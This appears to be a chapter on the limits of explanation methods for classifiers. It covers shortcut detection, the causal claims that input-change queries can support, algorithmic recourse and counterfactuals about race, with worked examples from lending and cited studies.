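A shortcut that nobody suspects is harder to find than an obvious one like the snow in the study of huskies and wolves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to one class. They confirmed that the models had learned the shortcut by adding it to other images, which changed the prediction to that class for more than 85% of them.

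Gradient-based attributions usually highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, even for models that ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues scored each attribution by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. For the dog photographs, the four methods averaged 0.71 to 0.88 when the model used the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 when it didn't. All the methods worked poorly for the blur.

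They also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the model might use a shortcut. The table gives median ratings. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. TCAV tests whether a model responds to a concept the user names. Influence functions show which training images most affected a prediction.

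| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Model with shortcut, no warning | Model with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model, although SmoothGrad and TCAV made people favor it less than the sound one. With a warning, only the people who saw TCAV rejected it.

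The study did not include LIME or SHAP, but one of its difficulties applies to them too. A method that greys out patches of a photograph can't reveal that the classifier depends on a tag if the tag isn't in the photograph, so the user has to pick photographs that contain the tag.

Later studies differ on how serious the problem is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures success differently and concludes that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes from experiments with watermarks and changes in lightness that explanations reflect how conspicuous a feature is, not how informative it is about the answer. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people tried to learn to predict a classifier's decisions. Those who saw uninformative explanations did worse than those who saw none.

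*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tests explanations for false alarms. It adds a bright pixel to test images of one class, or the word "peach" to test sentences, and checks whether explanations attribute the model's output to the addition. But a model can respond to a feature that was absent from its training data, so the attribution may be correct. Comparing the model's outputs with and without the addition would show whether it is.

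Someone who already suspects a cue can test it without an attribution. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers, starting with real examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label from the one it usually signals. If the model chooses the cue's usual label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, *UNMASK* tests the cue again on altered texts. For the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting", the first test would use posts about Christianity that contain the word. Such posts were rare in the training data, so there might be too few to detect even a strong shortcut.

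## Which causal claims input changes can support

Changing a feature and recording the output may not be enough to show that a model ignores race, or that a refused applicant should look for a better-paid job, and these two conclusions need different evidence. People easily draw such causal conclusions from queries because each query is a small experiment, and experiments are the standard way to show that one thing causes another.

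### Setting a value and observing the effect

James Woodward and Judea Pearl helped develop the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if setting X to a different value while holding other things fixed changes Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. A low reading often comes before a storm because low air pressure causes both. But moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather, so the reading doesn't cause the storm. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | do(reading)) equals P(storm), even though P(storm | reading) differs from P(storm).

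Even setting a value by hand can mislead. If the experimenter checks the air pressure first and moves the needle to match, low readings still come before storms. A doctor who gives patients a useless drug may see them recover because they expect it to work. Woodward therefore places four conditions on an intervention on X:

- It alone determines X, overriding X's usual causes.
- It affects Y only through X, which rules out the placebo effect.
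- It has no cause that also affects Y by another route, which rules out the experimenter who checks the air pressure.
- It leaves Y's other causes unchanged, apart from any that lie between X and Y.

A query usually meets all four, because the score depends only on the fields and setting one leaves the others unchanged. An investigator can also submit the same application twice with one field changed and compare the scores. Researchers in a drug trial can't make this comparison for a single patient, who either takes the drug or doesn't at any given time.

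A classifier's owner can spoil the experiment by recognising the auditor's account and answering its queries differently. The output then depends on who sent the query as well as on the feature the auditor changed. A scaffolded classifier, by contrast, uses only the fields in the application, so an altered application gets the same output as any other application with those values. Its outputs mislead the auditor only if the auditor generalises from them to real applicants.

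"With other things held fixed" can also refer to either a direct or a total effect. The direct effect of X on Y is how much Y changes when X changes and every other variable stays fixed, while the total effect also includes the changes in Y that X causes through other variables. If X raises Y by 2 directly but lowers it by 2 through a third variable, the total effect is zero. The two effects are the same on the lender's form, where changing one field doesn't alter another, but they often differ for the applicant.

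### The nearest possible world

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed another account of statements such as "if you had earned more, the lender would have approved you". On their account, such a statement is true if the second part holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the first part holds (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactuals*, 2019). Ignatiev and colleagues use a stricter reading, which treats each input as a possible world and requires all the nearest counterfactuals. Suppose a model approves anyone who has the third of three features or both of the first two. For a person with only the first, (1,0,0), the nearest approved inputs are (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), so the full explanation is "if you had had the second feature or the third, the model would have approved you".

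Whether a statement is true can depend on the distance measure. An example is the statement that the second lender, which scores payslips instead of jobs, would have refused the applicant (1,1,1) if the applicant had not had a job.

| Nearest world without a job | Input | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewest fields changed | (0,1,1) | 0.9 | approve |
| payslips stop when the job ends | (0,1,0) | 0.3 | refuse |

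Philosophers met the same difficulty with the claim that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. A world where he presses it and the wiring fails is much more like ours than a devastated one, so the claim is false if we judge by overall similarity. Lewis responded in 1979 by ranking the kinds of similarity. It matters most to avoid large violations of natural law, then to match our world exactly over as large a region of space and time as possible, and then to avoid even small violations. Approximate similarity in particular facts matters little or not at all. On this ranking, the closer world for the applicant is the one where everything is the same until the job ends, and the payslips then stop as usual.

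The interventionist account gives the same answer if we set the person's job and let its effects follow. The entry on causation suggests that Lewis's ranking works because it picks out roughly the relationships that hold under interventions. But Woodward (2023), in *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability*, doubts that the two accounts translate easily into each other. Lewis's account often needs a small "miracle" to start the alternative history, and it is unclear where to put the miracle without already knowing what causes what. A counterfactual search has the same problem, because the dependence of payslips on jobs can't be worked out by counting changed fields.

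Lewis's account and the interventionist account also disagree about ranges. Suppose Y is 3 only when X is exactly 1.5, its actual value. "If X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" is true on Lewis's account, because the closest world where X is in that range is the actual one. It is false on the interventionist account, which requires Y to be 3 whichever value in the range X is set to. An applicant told that an income between £40,000 and £60,000 would be enough needs the interventionist reading, because any income in that range should be enough.

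### From one output to a mechanism

The table lists five causal claims that people make on the basis of input changes, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it needs | What can break the inference |
|---|---|---|
| This changed input gives this output | a genuine answer from the model in use | a substituted answer, or an update to the model |
| The model responds to this feature across inputs of a stated kind | enough inputs of that kind, or an assumption that links them | attributions that fit opposite responses, or features that can replace one another |
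| The model relies on the feature in actual use | inputs that the model treats as it treats real ones | unrealistic inputs and scaffolds |
| The model works by a certain mechanism | evidence about its internal steps | a surrogate that matches the outputs but works differently |
| Changing the feature in the world would change the outcome | knowledge of causes outside the model | linked features, hidden causes and effects mistaken for causes |

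A single query can establish that a changed input gives a certain output, for example that the model approves an application with an income of £45,000. This holds even if the input is implausible or would count as an adversarial example. The query doesn't support the claim if the developer returns the model's answer to a different input. Goyal's team found this substitution much easier to detect with access to the model's internals.

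To show that a model responds to a feature across many inputs, an investigator has to specify which inputs. A person with a job and no payslips is a legitimate test case if the claim covers everything the application form accepts, but not if it covers only past applicants. SHAP values can't replace such tests, because a feature can have the same SHAP value in a model whose score rises with that feature and in one whose score falls.

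Changing one feature at a time can also miss a feature's effect, as with the planted rules that either of two words can trigger. Geneticists face this problem when they switch off one gene and a second takes over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can keep the second gene inactive and then vary the first. An auditor can likewise delete one word and then test the other.

It is harder to establish that a classifier actually uses a given input, as the scaffolded lender with ten matching fields shows. Suppose an auditor takes a real applicant with a yes in every field and changes only the job to no. The fields no longer match, so the lender uses the clean payment record and still approves, which makes the job seem irrelevant. If the auditor changes all ten fields together, the application looks real again and the lender refuses it. The second test shows that the lender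 relies on at least one of the ten fields, but it doesn't show which.

Even querying a program on every possible input can't establish its mechanism. One program could calculate the first lender's score from its formula while another looks it up in a table of eight rows, and both would give the same output for every input. Programs with the same outputs can also differ in their intermediate steps. Suppose one program computes Y = 2X and then Z = X + 3Y, while another computes Z = 7X directly. An investigator who can set only X gets the same Z from both, but someone with access to the first program's internals could set Y and see Z change by 3 for each unit change in Y.

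### What a finite number of queries leaves open

A scaffold is one example of a general problem. Unless an investigator has queried every possible input, someone could build a second model that copies the first model's outputs on the queried inputs and gives different outputs on the rest. More queries leave fewer inputs untested, but any conclusion about those inputs still requires an assumption.

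If the model can't distinguish test inputs from real ones, an auditor can draw a random sample of real applications and submit them through the usual channel. Suppose that changing a feature, along with the fields that depend on it, would alter the decision for at least 1% of applicants. A random sample of 300 would have at least a 95% chance of including one of them, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This calculation works for any kind of model, but it provides little information about effects on fewer than 1% of applicants, or about next year's applicants if they differ from this year's. The altered applications also have to look real, or a scaffold can detect them and send them to its harmless branch.

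If a classifier's score varies smoothly, queries can support conclusions about inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and the score changes by at most 0.05 when no feature moves by more than 0.05. With one feature, ten evenly spaced queries determine the score everywhere to within 0.05. With ten features, the same grid takes ten billion queries. Decision trees and scaffolds are not smooth, and someone who can only query a classifier can't confirm that it is.

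An investigator who knows the type of model may need far fewer queries. If the score is a sum of separate effects from 25 yes/no features, 26 queries are enough to work it out completely. If pairs of features can also interact, it takes 326, compared with more than 33 million for an unrestricted model. But the owner has to disclose the model's type, and the investigator has to trust the disclosure or verify it.

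Access to the internals can make that trust unnecessary. An investigator who reads the scaffold's code can find the branch that no query triggered. For suitable models, a solver like the one Ignatiev and colleagues used can prove that every input in a region gets the same decision. The investigator still has to check that the code or weights belong to the system that makes the real decisions.

### When a person changes a feature

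A refused applicant changes their life, not just a field on a form. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that advice should therefore describe an intervention in the world and include its effects on other features. In their example, a person has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and the lender approves when

salary + 5 × balance

reaches $225,000. This person's total is $200,000. A counterfactual search that changes one feature would suggest a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

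But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. Karimi and colleagues calculate the result of a $10,000 raise in three steps:

1. They work out what is particular to this person. Savings from salary explain 0.3 × $75,000 = $22,500 of the balance, which leaves $2,500 from other sources.
2. They set the salary to $85,000.
3. They recalculate everything that depends on it. The balance becomes 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

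The new total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of about 13% is enough, compared with the 33% the counterfactual suggested.

A counterfactual can also suggest too small a change, rather than too large a one as it did here. Suppose another lender approves applicants when their savings minus twice their debt is at least zero. An applicant with $10,000 in savings and $8,000 of debt has a total of −$6,000, and a counterfactual search suggests cutting the debt by $3,000.

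| Action | Savings | Debt | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $10,000 | $8,000 | −$6,000 | refuse |
| change only the debt field | $10,000 | $5,000 | $0 | approve |
| repay $3,000 from savings | $7,000 | $5,000 | −$3,000 | refuse |
| repay $6,000 from savings | $4,000 | $2,000 | $0 | approve |

The counterfactual describes the model correctly, but an applicant who repays the $3,000 from savings is refused again. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the listed features is guaranteed to produce the counterfactual input only if those features don't affect any others. Otherwise, the person must keep the affected features from changing, for example by repaying the debt with money from a relative.

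Actions also differ in how they change a feature. A person who borrows $5,000 to raise their balance can keep saving from their salary, so the loan adds to the usual cause of the balance without replacing it. Some features can only be changed indirectly. A person can't choose a new credit score, but it may rise when their savings do. A search can miss such options if it treats the score as fixed, or recommend something the person can't do if it treats the score as freely adjustable.

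Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German Credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classified as a risk, the ordinary search recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, because a smaller loan would also shorten the repayment period by two months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people, the ordinary recommendations required on average 39% more effort with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree.

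These savings in effort depend on the causal model. Karimi and colleagues chose which features affect which and estimated the strength of the effects with linear regressions. They then used that model to compare the recommendations, and they prove that under this model their method never requires more effort than the ordinary one. The figures therefore show how much effort people could save if the causal model is right, but they don't test the model. The calculation also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the relationships stay the same over time. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach to cases where the causal model is uncertain.

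### When the outcome is not the model's decision

Recourse concerns the lender's decision, and a change such as getting a job may win approval without making the person more likely to repay. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the example of ice cream and drowning. A model trained on ice-cream sales may predict more drownings when someone raises the sales figure, although banning ice cream would not prevent any.

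They ask when a model's response to a feature does reveal a direct cause of the real outcome. For each person, they compare the predictions with the feature set to 1 and to 0, keep the other features unchanged, and average the differences. They conclude that this average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause, under these conditions:

- The model has learned the true probability of the outcome for every combination of features.
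- The statistical dependencies in the data match the causal structure, with no coincidental cancellations.
- The data include every relevant variable.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.

These conditions are hard to meet. The lender's data contain nobody with a job and no payslips, so a model trained on them can't learn how often such people repay. In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, the glucose reading violates the last condition, which is why a good classifier's prediction depends on breakfast. A zero average is also weaker evidence of no effect than the theorem suggests, because a feature that raises the risk for half the population and lowers it equally for the other half averages zero.

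If some causes are missing from the data, the average can still identify features that stand in for them, but it can also identify features that are not causes. Cheng and colleagues report that the false results their independence test can't remove were rare in their experiments. They conclude that the average can't support any causal reading when a missing cause has no cause or effect among the features.

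### Counterfactuals about race

Some changes are hard even to define. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) compare two explanations for why a lender refused a loan to an imaginary applicant, Nora: she would have received it if her income had been $60,000 instead of $40,000, and she would have received it if she had not been Latina. The second explanation requires us to imagine the same person with a different race and everything else unchanged.

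Whether it makes sense to change Nora's race and leave the rest of her life alone depends on what race is. Kasirzadeh and Smart distinguish three views. Biological essentialists treat race as a set of inherited physical traits, sceptics deny that races exist, and social constructivists hold that history and relations of power created racial categories. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that only the first view allows such a change, and that this view is scientifically outdated. If race partly consists of how a society has treated someone, a different race would probably have meant a different school, neighbourhood or income.

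Matt Kusner and colleagues, who proposed a causal definition of fairness in 2017, anticipated this kind of objection and suggested intervening on one aspect of race, such as the race that a decision-maker perceives. Some statisticians similarly hold that a causal claim has no clear meaning until someone specifies the manipulation it refers to. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the suggestion because there is no agreed account of what people perceive as race either. That is a good reason to describe the manipulation precisely, but not to abandon it. An investigator can send a lender two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and interpret the result without settling what race is.

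Queries about a recorded category are clear for the same reason. Switching the race field in the Wachter team's law-school network shows whether the network uses that field. It doesn't show what grade a particular student would have received as a person of another race, because their earlier grades and test score might also have differed. A model that ignores the field can still treat the groups differently through other features, as the census model retrained to ignore sex did.

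Kasirzadeh and Smart ask developers who use such counterfactuals to state what they take race to be and why, whom they consulted, and what they hold fixed. They also ask developers to check whether the answer changes when they use a causal model instead of the nearest possible world, and to consider what they lose by turning race into a variable. They don't propose banning these counterfactuals.

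### The comparison with drug trials

Many decisions don't require knowing the mechanism. If a trial shows that patients who take a drug are more likely to recover, doctors can reasonably prescribe it before anyone knows how it works. The same reasoning supports judging a classifier by its behaviour on a good sample of cases. A regulator can check whether a lender's program approves men more often than equally qualified women by comparing its decisions, without knowing how it calculates them.

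This argument holds for claims about individual outputs and about responses across a stated population. It also holds for claims about what the model relies on in actual use, if the sample comes from actual use and the model can't distinguish the altered cases from real ones. But unlike a patient's body in a medical trial, a lender's classifier can be designed to detect an audit and behave differently. The auditor therefore needs safeguards similar to blinding in medicine, such as submitting applications through ordinary accounts.

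The argument doesn't extend to mechanisms, since drug trials don't establish those either. Drug trials do provide good evidence about effects in the world, but they change what happens to patients, whereas a query changes only a record. An equivalent trial for loans would offer a random half of refused applicants help with finding work, then compare how many in each half the lender approves or how many repay. Such a trial could show that the help works even if nobody knew how the lender's model used employment.
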